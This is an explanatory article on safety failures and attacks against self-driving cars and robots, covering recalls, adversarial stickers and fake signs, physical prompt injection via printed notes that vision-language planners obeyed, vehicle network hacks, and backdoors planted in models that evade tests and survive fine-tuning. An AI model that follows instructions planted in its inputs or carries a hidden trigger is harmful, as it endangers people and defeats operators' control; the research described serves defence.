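Waymo's construction-zone recall may have involved a failure to recognize the zones. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the defect to the software putting too high a priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

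The first is a planning fault, in which the car recognizes the closure but gives more weight to avoiding something else. The second is a perception fault, which could come from a detector trained on too few closures of a certain layout or from a poor rule for deciding when a row of cones marks a closed lane. Waymo's "and/or" wording does not specify how many of the 13 events involved each fault.

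In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Slowing down gives the car more time to react even if recognition remains imperfect. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff do more to help.

Waymo had updated every affected car by 29 June and resumed public freeway rides a month later, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

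California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

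The department cited the danger to the public and did not publicly attribute the incidents to training or planning. The incidents show that the June repair did not cover every closure the cars would encounter. Cars with this weakness could still have a low overall crash rate, because freeway closures make up a small share of all driving.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down, and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads. More training images of floods would not have corrected the car's response in this case, because the software had already detected the hazard.

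Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, on the day of the incident. While it developed a permanent repair, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In the mixture formula, this lowers *p*, the share of scenes that the system handles badly, but not the error rate in those scenes. An operator can make such a change within hours, but its success depends on predicting where the hazard will occur, which is easier for flooding from heavy rain than for flooding from a burst water main.

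### Smoke, glare and dust

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of an active fire. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had put out cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed as a remote operator guided it. Emergency workers afterwards blocked two of the three lanes with cones.

Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles running the software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company wrote that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. Zoox spent just over two weeks investigating the root cause but left its conclusion out of the report. It said the 15 July update enhanced an existing ability to detect smoke, so the developers had anticipated smoke to some extent. Heavy smoke is probably rare in driving data, so a training gap is plausible, but a badly chosen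 detection threshold or a weak rule for responding to smoke could have had the same result.

Zoox said this was the only event of its kind it had experienced. Its fleet had only 105 vehicles, so the lack of other events is weak evidence of how the software would behave in another fire.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system relies only on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, and introduced a degradation detection system meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. NHTSA began an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. By March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal.

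According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an improved degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals eliminated the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed its update or which cars had it.

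NHTSA pointed to the limits of camera-only perception and of the software that checks it, and did not name a training fault. The "labeling limitations" it mentioned at Tesla were in the company's crash records and had made it harder to find all the relevant crashes, so NHTSA suspects that Tesla under-reported them for part of the period. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from 2.4 million in the earlier stage.

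### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have developed more general programs that check, while a system is running, whether an input differs from the training data. These programs score how unfamiliar each input is and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The vehicle can then slow down, rely on another sensor, request remote help or stop.

The simplest score uses the model's confidence. A classifier gives each possible label a raw number and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the highest probability is low, the program treats the input as unfamiliar. This method can miss unfamiliar inputs because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw numbers. Suppose a model gives "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist" the numbers 10, 2 and 1 for a clear image of a car, and 3, −5 and −6 for a strange object. The probability of "car" is 99.95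 per cent in both cases, even though the raw numbers for the strange object are much lower.

The energy score keeps that information. It adds up the exponentials of the raw numbers and takes the logarithm, which gives about 10 for the first image and 3 for the second. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation, or run several separately trained models and check whether their outputs differ.

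Performance depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data. OpenOOD, a public benchmark for these methods, measures how often a program gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. In results from 2023 for a standard image classifier, the simple confidence score achieved about 85 per cent on unfamiliar images that were very different from the training categories and about 76 per cent on similar ones. A stronger method, ASH, achieved about 96 per cent on the very different images but about 78 per cent on the similar ones.

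Results on road scenes have improved faster. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that Chan and colleagues released in 2021, tests whether a program can mark anything unusual in an image, such as an animal on the road. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the unusual pixels, the simple confidence score also flagged about 72 per cent of the ordinary ones. By 2023, a method called RbA had reduced that share to about 5 per cent. However, the main test set contains only 100 images, and the best version of RbA was trained on scenes with unrelated objects pasted into them. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in smoke or glare, which affect the whole image.

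Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would be too high for a whole vehicle. Suppose a program detects 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, of which 100 are unfamiliar, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 50 would be correct, and a car that stopped for every alarm would itself be a hazard. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about half the alarms would be correct.

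If the vehicle responded safely to every correct alarm, unfamiliar scenes would add 0.001 per cent to the error rate instead of 0.02 per cent. This calculation assumes that the model errs equally often in the unfamiliar scenes that the program detects and in those it misses. That is doubtful for programs that rely on the model's confidence, since they tend to miss inputs where the model's confidence is high but its output is wrong.

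An alarm for unfamiliar inputs also doesn't reliably identify danger. An unusual advertisement on a passing bus may trigger the alarm even though it doesn't affect driving, while a pedestrian detector can miss someone in an ordinary scene that triggers no alarm. Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no learning method can guarantee good detection for every kind of unfamiliar input when the familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Developers therefore have to decide which kinds matter and test for those.

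An alarm helps only if it leads to the right response. Waymo's car detected the flood and drove on, and in Austin a request for human help produced the wrong answer. Stopping is reasonable on a quiet street but can cause a collision on a freeway. An attacker could also easily halt a vehicle by placing something harmless but unfamiliar in its view. Raising the alarm's threshold would make this harder, but the alarm would then miss more of the scenes it is meant to catch.

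## Objects and images designed to fool a learned model

An adversarial input is an object, image or signal designed to make a learned model give a wrong output, such as a poster that a car's software reads as a speed limit sign. Flashing lights and smoke can also confuse a detector, but without anyone intending it. An adversarial input doesn't require changing the model, whereas a planted trigger works only if someone has tampered with the model beforehand. Most of the research concerns cameras, but false lidar and radar signals can also fool a model.

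### Searching for the most harmful change

Training adjusts a model to reduce its error, whereas an attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error. If *f* is the model, *x* the original image, *y* the correct answer and *L* a measure of error, the attacker looks for the change

δ* = arg max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), over all δ in *S*.

*S* is the set of allowed changes, such as changes too faint for a person to notice or changes confined to a small patch. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead looks for the change that brings the output closest to that answer.

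A designed change can affect a model's output far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of a million pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and detects a stop sign if the total is high enough. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. Random noise of that size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by about 0.01. Real detectors are more complicated, but small changes can add up in a similar way. A detector can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still be vulnerable to designed changes.

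Finding an input that fools a model is easiest for an attacker who has a copy of the model. An attacker without a copy can send the model many inputs and observe its outputs, or design a deceptive input using a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

### Distance, angle and light

A vehicle's camera sees a road sign from changing distances and angles, in sun or shade, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. A pattern designed to fool a model in one exact image usually stops working when the distance, angle, lighting or colours change. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that such patterns therefore posed little threat to moving vehicles, because models correctly classified most photographs of altered signs taken from various distances and angles.

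Athalye and colleagues soon published a method that overcomes this problem, expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the pattern with the highest average error over a range *T* of simulated viewing conditions:

δ* = arg max E[*L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, δ)), *y*)], over all δ in *S*.

Here *t* is one viewing condition drawn at random from *T*, such as "20 metres away, slightly to the left, at dusk", and E is the average over all the conditions in *T*. Suppose one pattern fools the model every time in the first of ten conditions but 10 per cent of the time in the other nine, an average of 19 per cent. A second pattern fools it 70 per cent of the time in all ten. Someone who tested only the first condition would choose the first pattern, even though the second works better on average.

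Like the developer of a detector, the attacker has to anticipate the conditions of use. The pattern works in the conditions the attacker planned for, but an unexpected camera or thick fog can still defeat it.

### The early stop-sign experiments

In the best-known demonstration, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier identified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves, gave it images already cropped to the sign, and did not use its output to control a car. The experiment showed that a printed pattern could still fool a classifier when the viewpoint changed, but many later writers treated it as proof that someone could make a self-driving car run a stop sign.

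A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. The change attempted in the 2018 experiment seems to have been unusually difficult. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested five changes and found that turning a stop sign into a speed sign was the hardest, probably because the two look so different.

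The 2018 method still works on some research models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used it to design stickers for a real speed limit sign, then photographed the sign from four distances. Four ordinary models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. A new training method raised this to 12 of 16, but the stickers were not designed to defeat the improved models.

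### Thirty tests on production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested how well published attacks work on the sign recognition in cars on the market. Their study covered four car models and 30 test combinations, and they presented it at a security conference in 2025.

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 cases. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks, but it was 100 per cent against one car's stop-sign function. The low average combines many complete failures with a few complete successes, so it describes none of the cars well.

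The researchers drove at 5 mph in sunny weather and ran each test three times. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing in all three runs, so the tests could miss it.

The main finding is that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the detector stopped picking it up. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

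If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* moments, and the moments are independent, the chances of success are

hiding a real sign: *p*ⁿ
showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, hiding a sign succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and showing a false one almost 100 per cent. A paper that counted individual frames would report 90 per cent for both. To hide the sign in 90 per cent of drives, an attacker would need to succeed at about 99 per cent of moments. A false sign that works at only 10 per cent of moments would register in 65 per cent of drives.

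Treating the ten moments as independent is a simplification, because successive frames look alike and a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If an attack always succeeded or failed at all ten moments together, hiding a sign and showing one would each work 90 per cent of the time. The true figure for each should lie between 90 per cent and the figure that assumes independence.

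The slow driving may also have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. Over the same stretch of road, a car at 5 mph has seven times as many chances to detect a sign as a car at 35 mph. If the faster car has ten chances and the slower one has 70, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 35 per cent for the faster car and 0.06 per cent for the slower one. An attacker also needs to hide a stop sign only until the car is too close to stop.

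Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of older attacks using measures that account for memory, and some earlier conclusions no longer held. But memory cannot fully explain the low success rate, because the one car without memory also resisted the attacks. Another likely reason is that many patterns work only on the model they were designed for.

### False signs

If memory makes it easier to fool a car with a false sign, such attacks should work well on production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, using computer-generated images that look like street art or advertising to people but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. They drove cars from two major brands past the images ten times per scenario, clearing the car's memory between runs. The false sign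 appeared on the car's display in 97 per cent of runs.

The images also worked on models the researchers had not designed them for. In digital tests, an older attack fooled its target detector 98.6 per cent of the time but seven other detectors only about 5 per cent on average. The new images fooled all eight detectors an average of 82.7 per cent of the time.

Outdoors, Ma and colleagues filmed the images from up to 30 metres away, at different angles and in different light. The images fooled the detector in 83.3 per cent of frames overall, but the false stop sign's rate fell from 85.4 per cent in sunshine to 47.8 per cent at night. In a system with memory, even the night-time rate gives a false sign more than a 99 per cent chance of registering over ten independent moments, by the formula above.

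The researchers also compared how people and detectors recognize a stop sign. When the image lacked the word "STOP", only 19 per cent of people's answers identified it as a stop sign, but the detector still did so 82 per cent of the time. The detector had learned to recognize stop signs without depending much on the word. The bear detector that relied on snow had the same kind of training fault. Ordinary test images would seldom reveal this fault in the stop sign detector, because a real stop sign has the right shape, colour and word together.

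People might still notice these images. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought they saw a real sign, and 41 per cent thought the image could plausibly appear in daily life.

Existing defences performed poorly. A filter that masks suspicious areas of the image reduced the attack's success rate to 44 per cent, but also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4 per cent. Another filter preserved 97 per cent of genuine detections but let 83 per cent of the attacks through. A third method, which compared the image's meaning with the detector's label, caught false signs without text but missed those with text.

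The road tests covered only two cars and two types of sign, and they measured what appeared on a display. A driver who sees a 5 km/h limit on the dashboard of an ordinary car will probably ignore it, but the same error would be far more serious in a car that adjusts its speed automatically.

### From a wrong label to a wrong movement

The false signs shown to production cars fooled the whole recognition system, but the researchers did not test whether the cars would brake, so the result falls between model-level and system-level success.

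*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) points out that attacks can make a detector miss more than 70 per cent of objects and still fail in closed-loop tests.

Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison for false stop signs, with ten simulated drives for each attack. Their images made the car stop unnecessarily every time, while three older versions never did. This was mainly because the detector recognized the new images from about 30 metres, but one of the older ones only from about 15, which left too little time to affect the car's decisions. A comparison of single frames at close range would not have shown this difference.

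An attack can also change a vehicle's movements without causing it to mislabel an object. A stereo camera estimates distance by matching points between two images taken side by side. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) explains that repeating patterns can disturb this matching. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on one commercial camera. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The attack worked against conventional matching programs as well as learned ones, so better training alone would not remove the weakness.

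End-to-end driving systems have had fewer such tests, and *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied their resistance to attack in a closed loop. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) has begun to compare systems in this setting. It placed printed patterns in a driving simulator to hide a pedestrian at a crossing and to affect steering on a highway. The systems it tested use only cameras, so they cannot check a false image against lidar.

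### Robot arms that follow written instructions

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model instead produces a robot's movements directly. If a person tells such a robot to put a toy duck in a bowl, one model handles everything from the camera image to the arm's motion. The robot has no separate detector, tracker or planner that might stop an error.

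Printed patterns have made real robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models fail much more often. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a pattern placed in the workspace reduced the success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials in each condition. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), an arm moved a duck correctly in 19 of 20 trials normally and in 5 of 20 under attack.

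Some of these failures may have little to do with the pattern's design. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that its physical patches made a robot model fail 100 per cent of the time when the attacker had full access to the model, and 79.3 per cent of the time without access. But the same model failed 23.5 per cent of the time with no patch, and 39.5 per cent with a harmless one. The failure rate with a harmless patch was therefore about half the rate for the attack without access. The extra failures caused by a harmless patch are also a problem in themselves, since homes and factories are full of unfamiliar objects.

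In the same work, a test on a real arm gives stronger evidence of control. The arm stopped when the researchers put the printed pattern in front of its camera, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

An adversarial object has less effect on a robot with several cameras if some of them cannot see it. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), task success fell by 14 to 19 per cent when one camera saw the object and by 31 to 40 per cent when three did. The cameras on the robot's wrists mattered more than the one above it, probably because they capture more of the detail needed for gripping.

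*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* describes another check, which compares the arm's position in the image with the position measured by its joint sensors. A printed pattern can disturb the visual estimate but not the sensor reading. Changes in lighting and background did not disrupt the comparison, which matters because frequent false alarms would make the check unusable.

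### Text taken as an instruction

Vision-language models can read text in images, so an attacker may be able to direct a robot by placing written instructions in view of its camera. The model is supposed to take instructions from the operator's message and use the image only for information about the scene. But it processes both together, and nothing in its design guarantees that it won't follow instructions that appear in the image.

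In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested a printed-sign attack on a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path. The right decision was to stop, but the attacker used the sign to tell the car to proceed. The researchers varied the lighting and positions and recorded the decision for each image from the car's camera.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the blocking vehicle | Sign beside the route |
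|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

*Share of decisions to proceed*

In one case, GPT-4o mentioned the risk of a collision in its written explanation but took the sign as evidence that it was safe to move forward. Like Waymo's car, which had detected the flood, the model detected the hazard but chose the wrong response.

In a closed-loop simulation of an emergency landing, a drone always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign. With a sign on the less safe roof, it went there in 92 per cent of runs.

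Burbano and colleagues used a search like the one for printed patterns, but varied both the wording and the appearance of the sign. On still images of the landing task, poor wording led GPT-4o to the wrong roof 6 per cent of the time even with the best colours. Good wording in plain colours succeeded 26 per cent of the time, and the best combination 73 per cent. A sign designed for a single image succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that image but 48 per cent on new ones. Averaging over conditions by designing the sign for many images at once kept the rate at 71 per cent. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), on wearable cameras, averages over the questions a user is likely to ask, because the attacker does not know the exact question in advance.

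A model's response to such text varies widely. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot's worktable with a printed note among plastic fruit and vegetables. They asked three models to plan a sorting task, in 5,670 trials. Neither a harmless note nor notes that resembled ordinary labels ever caused the errors they were looking for. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator or safety system caused them in 57 to 80 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the researchers phrased the task.

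A note works only if the model detects it and then follows it, so the success rate is roughly the product of the two probabilities. For GPT-4o, the rate is 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 27 per cent.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Obeyed it, if mentioned | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Attack succeeded | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| After an instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
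| After a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| After software masked all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini detected the notes more often than GPT-4o but followed them less often after detecting them. The researchers inferred this from the models' written explanations, which can leave out things that influenced an answer.

GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, because notes that rewrote the rule then began to work. An integrator might reasonably have expected more detailed orders to make the robot safer.

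Masking all text stopped every attack in the experiment, but a robot needs to read to fetch medicine or find a warehouse shelf, and a driving system has to respond to temporary signs, including those that workers hold up. Burbano and colleagues also reject accepting only authenticated instructions, because a vehicle on a public street cannot know in advance everyone who may legitimately direct it. They argue that the model has to judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. A simpler safeguard for the robotic car would be a separate braking function that measures the distance to an obstacle and takes no instructions from the language model.

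These figures come from models that newer ones have since replaced. Samarakoon and colleagues also used still photographs, and the arm never moved. Other experiments leave out the camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), for example, fed the attacker's text straight to the language model and describes its success rates as an upper limit, because a real camera would misread some of the words. But the weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by an average of 26 per cent.

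### Overstated danger or accidental protection

Tests on production cars support the view that laboratory attacks overstate the danger, at least for attacks that hide signs. Most published attacks had no effect on most of the cars. Laboratory success rates were often calculated over single frames, on models the attacker could inspect, with no tracker, memory or second sensor to correct errors.

However, a low average success rate is less reassuring when attackers can choose which attack to use, because someone who buys or rents the same model of car can try several published attacks in private and keep one that works. For such an attacker, the relevant success rate against the vulnerable stop-sign function is 100 per cent.

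Some of the protection also seems to be a side effect of features with other purposes. Sign memory, which is useful when a lorry briefly blocks the view, makes real signs harder to hide but false signs easier to show. An update that shortened the memory could remove the protection without lowering the detector's accuracy, so manufacturers' usual tests might not reveal the change. Differences between detectors are also an unreliable defence, because Ma and colleagues' images worked on most of the models they tried.

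For false signs, results from two production cars favour this second view. The evidence is less settled for robots controlled by vision-language models, because the experiments used research set-ups and a commercial product may have more checks. The integrator would have to add those checks deliberately, since a single model that reads the scene and decides what to do has fewer stages that could stop an error by chance.

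A car could compare a new speed limit with its map and the speed of surrounding traffic before slowing down. A 5 km/h sign on a motorway would fail both comparisons. Near roadworks, however, an unexpected limit is often genuine and the map may be out of date. The car would therefore still need a safe response when the sign and the map do not match, such as slowing gradually while it looks for a second sign.

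## Flaws and backdoors in bought-in code, models and data

Misleading signs and printed patterns can fool models that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker with access to a supplier can also plant a weakness in a component before the integrator receives it. An honest supplier can pass one on without knowing. The integrator may have no way to find it. Suppliers often deliver programs in compiled form, without the source code. A trained model arrives as a file of millions or billions of numbers, which the integrator can read but can't use to tell how the model will respond to a particular scene. The training data usually stays with the supplier, who may have bought some of it from another company.

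ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, observed in about 2022 that many organisations outsource some or all of their model training and data collection because the work is expensive. It advised them to find out where their data came from, how it had been changed, and who had had access to it. An integrator at the end of a long chain of suppliers can seldom answer these questions alone.

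### Weaknesses in driving code

In *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) searched 20 releases of three open-source projects, Autoware, Apollo and AirSim (a Microsoft simulator for cars and drones). They used CodeQL, a tool that traces how data moves through a program without running it and flags code that matches known kinds of mistake. With 37 queries, they found 12 types of weakness.

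Two types made up about three-quarters of the findings. Integer overflow, in which a number is too large for its allotted space, as on the first Ariane 5 flight, accounted for 59.6 per cent. Another 16.1 per cent were improper input validation, in which a program uses data without checking it first.

One flaw in Autoware was in a check meant to keep a selected region inside a camera image. The program added the region's starting position to its width, and shortened the region if the total was larger than the image. If the program stores these values as 32-bit numbers, any total above 4,294,967,295 starts again from 0. A starting position of 4,294,967,290 and a width of 10 add up to 4, so the region passes the check although it lies far outside the image. The program may then crash or read the wrong part of its memory. A working detector would never send such a position, so ordinary driving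 would not expose the fault, but an attacker who could send messages to this component might trigger it.

The findings were concentrated in code that handles sensor data. An average Apollo release had about 114 warnings in its main modules, and 63 of them were in the drivers that receive data from lidars, satellite receivers and other hardware. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such code has more weaknesses because it is complex, mixes programming languages and interacts with many devices. However, they compared total counts without adjusting for module size, so sensor code may have more warnings partly because there is more of it. The pattern also comes mainly from Apollo, since Autoware had only about ten findings per release.

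Some weaknesses came from outside code. Apollo's copy of RTKLIB, a positioning library, averaged 15 errors (the more serious category), almost as many as the 17 in all of Apollo's main modules combined. Updating outside libraries can reduce errors. In Apollo 9.0.0, errors in code brought in by the build process fell by 51, although errors in Apollo's own code increased. Weaknesses often remained for more than six months, and in AirSim the pattern hardly changed for 15 months.

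These findings are warnings from a tool, which the researchers did not use to attack a vehicle. They reported six frequent problems to the developers, two in Autoware and four in Apollo. Autoware's developers fixed both within a month, but the study describes no fix for Apollo's four. The response shows only that some developers considered the problems worth fixing, though the researchers took it as evidence that the weaknesses have a tangible effect on driving systems.

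The ranking also depends on the analysis tool. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied three other tools to Apollo, Autoware and openpilot. The most frequent problems it found were poor handling of unexpected conditions and careless use of memory. An integrator who scans a supplier's code with only one tool will therefore miss some kinds of weakness.

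### From the dashboard to the steering

A car's radio plays no part in driving, but it may share a network with components that do. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) took control of some functions of a Jeep Cherokee from a distance. Their work answered critics who had dismissed experiments on car networks because the attacker needed close physical access.

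The researchers entered through the head unit, a dashboard computer supplied by Harman Kardon that runs the radio and screen. A gateway chip stood between this computer and the CAN bus, which carries commands to the brakes and steering, so the head unit could not send those commands directly. But the gateway accepted new software without verifying it, so the researchers used the head unit to reprogram the gateway and then sent the commands they wanted. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019), Miller doubts that they would have continued if the gateway had verified its software.

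CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, recorded that the researchers could disable the transmission and, at lower speeds, apply or disable the brakes. At first they could steer only when the Jeep was in reverse. A year later they made it turn sharply at speed, but this required a direct connection to the car's network (Fowler, 2016). Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the first demonstration. Miller recalls that during hundreds of attacks the Jeep took no significant defensive action and sent its manufacturer no alerts.

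In 2025, researchers presented a similar route through a 2020 Nissan Leaf. They entered the dashboard system over Bluetooth, set up a lasting internet connection, and controlled functions including the steering while the car was moving, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) shows that the Leaf also had a gateway that filtered messages. A gateway is therefore not enough on its own, and the integrator has to establish which messages it lets through and who can change its software. Nissan had confirmed the findings in January 2024, but it declined to describe its countermeasures.

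The entry point can also be outside the vehicle. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes an audit of a carmaker in which a flaw in a contractor's public web application gave access to the telematics system, which connects the cars to the company. An attacker could have forced gear shifts or switched off the engine of a moving car. Highways News' *Kaspersky uncovers vehicle telematics flaws that could let hackers take control* adds that the carmaker had not adequately separated its networks. Kaspersky, which sells security services, did not name the carmaker, so outsiders cannot easily check the account.

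All of these vehicles had human drivers, who could at least try to stop. A driverless vehicle with the same weakness would need an independent way to detect false commands and stop safely.

Some commercial robots have even less separation between setup functions and movement. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth function that connects robots from the Chinese company Unitree to Wi-Fi. A nearby attacker could run commands with full control of the robot by entering a malicious network setting. According to *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids because they shared firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. An infected robot could also infect others within Bluetooth range, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

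In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over a Unitree humanoid, the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes the one that began over Bluetooth. The robot required a secret key before anyone could change its Wi-Fi settings, and it relied on Unitree's cloud service to check who owned the robot before releasing that key. The service made no such check and gave the key to anyone with a Unitree account. A memory error in the Wi-Fi setup code then gave the attacker full control of the computer that moves the robot.

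Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before the disclosure. It released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not tested it, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme had demonstrated the attack spreading between robots, but only with two robots in one room.

Modern Robotics also describes flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could open the control page without logging in, watch through the cameras and steer the robot. Spain's cybersecurity agency reported no fix. An attacker with this kind of access can control the robot without fooling its learned models.

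### How a backdoor enters a model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To create one, an attacker trains the model on ordinary examples with correct answers, together with examples that contain the trigger and have the answers the attacker wants. Training then minimizes

*L* = *L*(ordinary examples) + λ × *L*(triggered examples),

where *L* measures error and λ sets how much weight the backdoor receives. The two goals rarely conflict, because the trigger tells the model which kind of example it is processing.

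In an early demonstration from 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a model to classify a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The model still classified ordinary signs correctly.

An accuracy test will usually miss such a backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one scene in a million. A test with 10,000 randomly chosen scenes has a 99 per cent chance of not including it. If the trigger did appear in one scene, the backdoor would add a single error that looked like any other.

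An attacker can make accidental discovery even less likely by choosing a more complicated trigger. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger was a pattern of movement by several nearby vehicles. The researchers also trained the driving models to behave normally unless they encountered the exact pattern. No single image contains such a trigger, so inspecting images one at a time would not reveal it.

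### Backdoors that survive further training

Integrators often fine-tune a general model, meaning they continue training it on their own data. This changes the model's internal numbers and can erase a backdoor. *BadVLA* (2025) planted a backdoor in the part of a robot model that processes images, then kept that part fixed while training the rest on clean data. A user who fine-tunes the whole model changes the image-processing part too.

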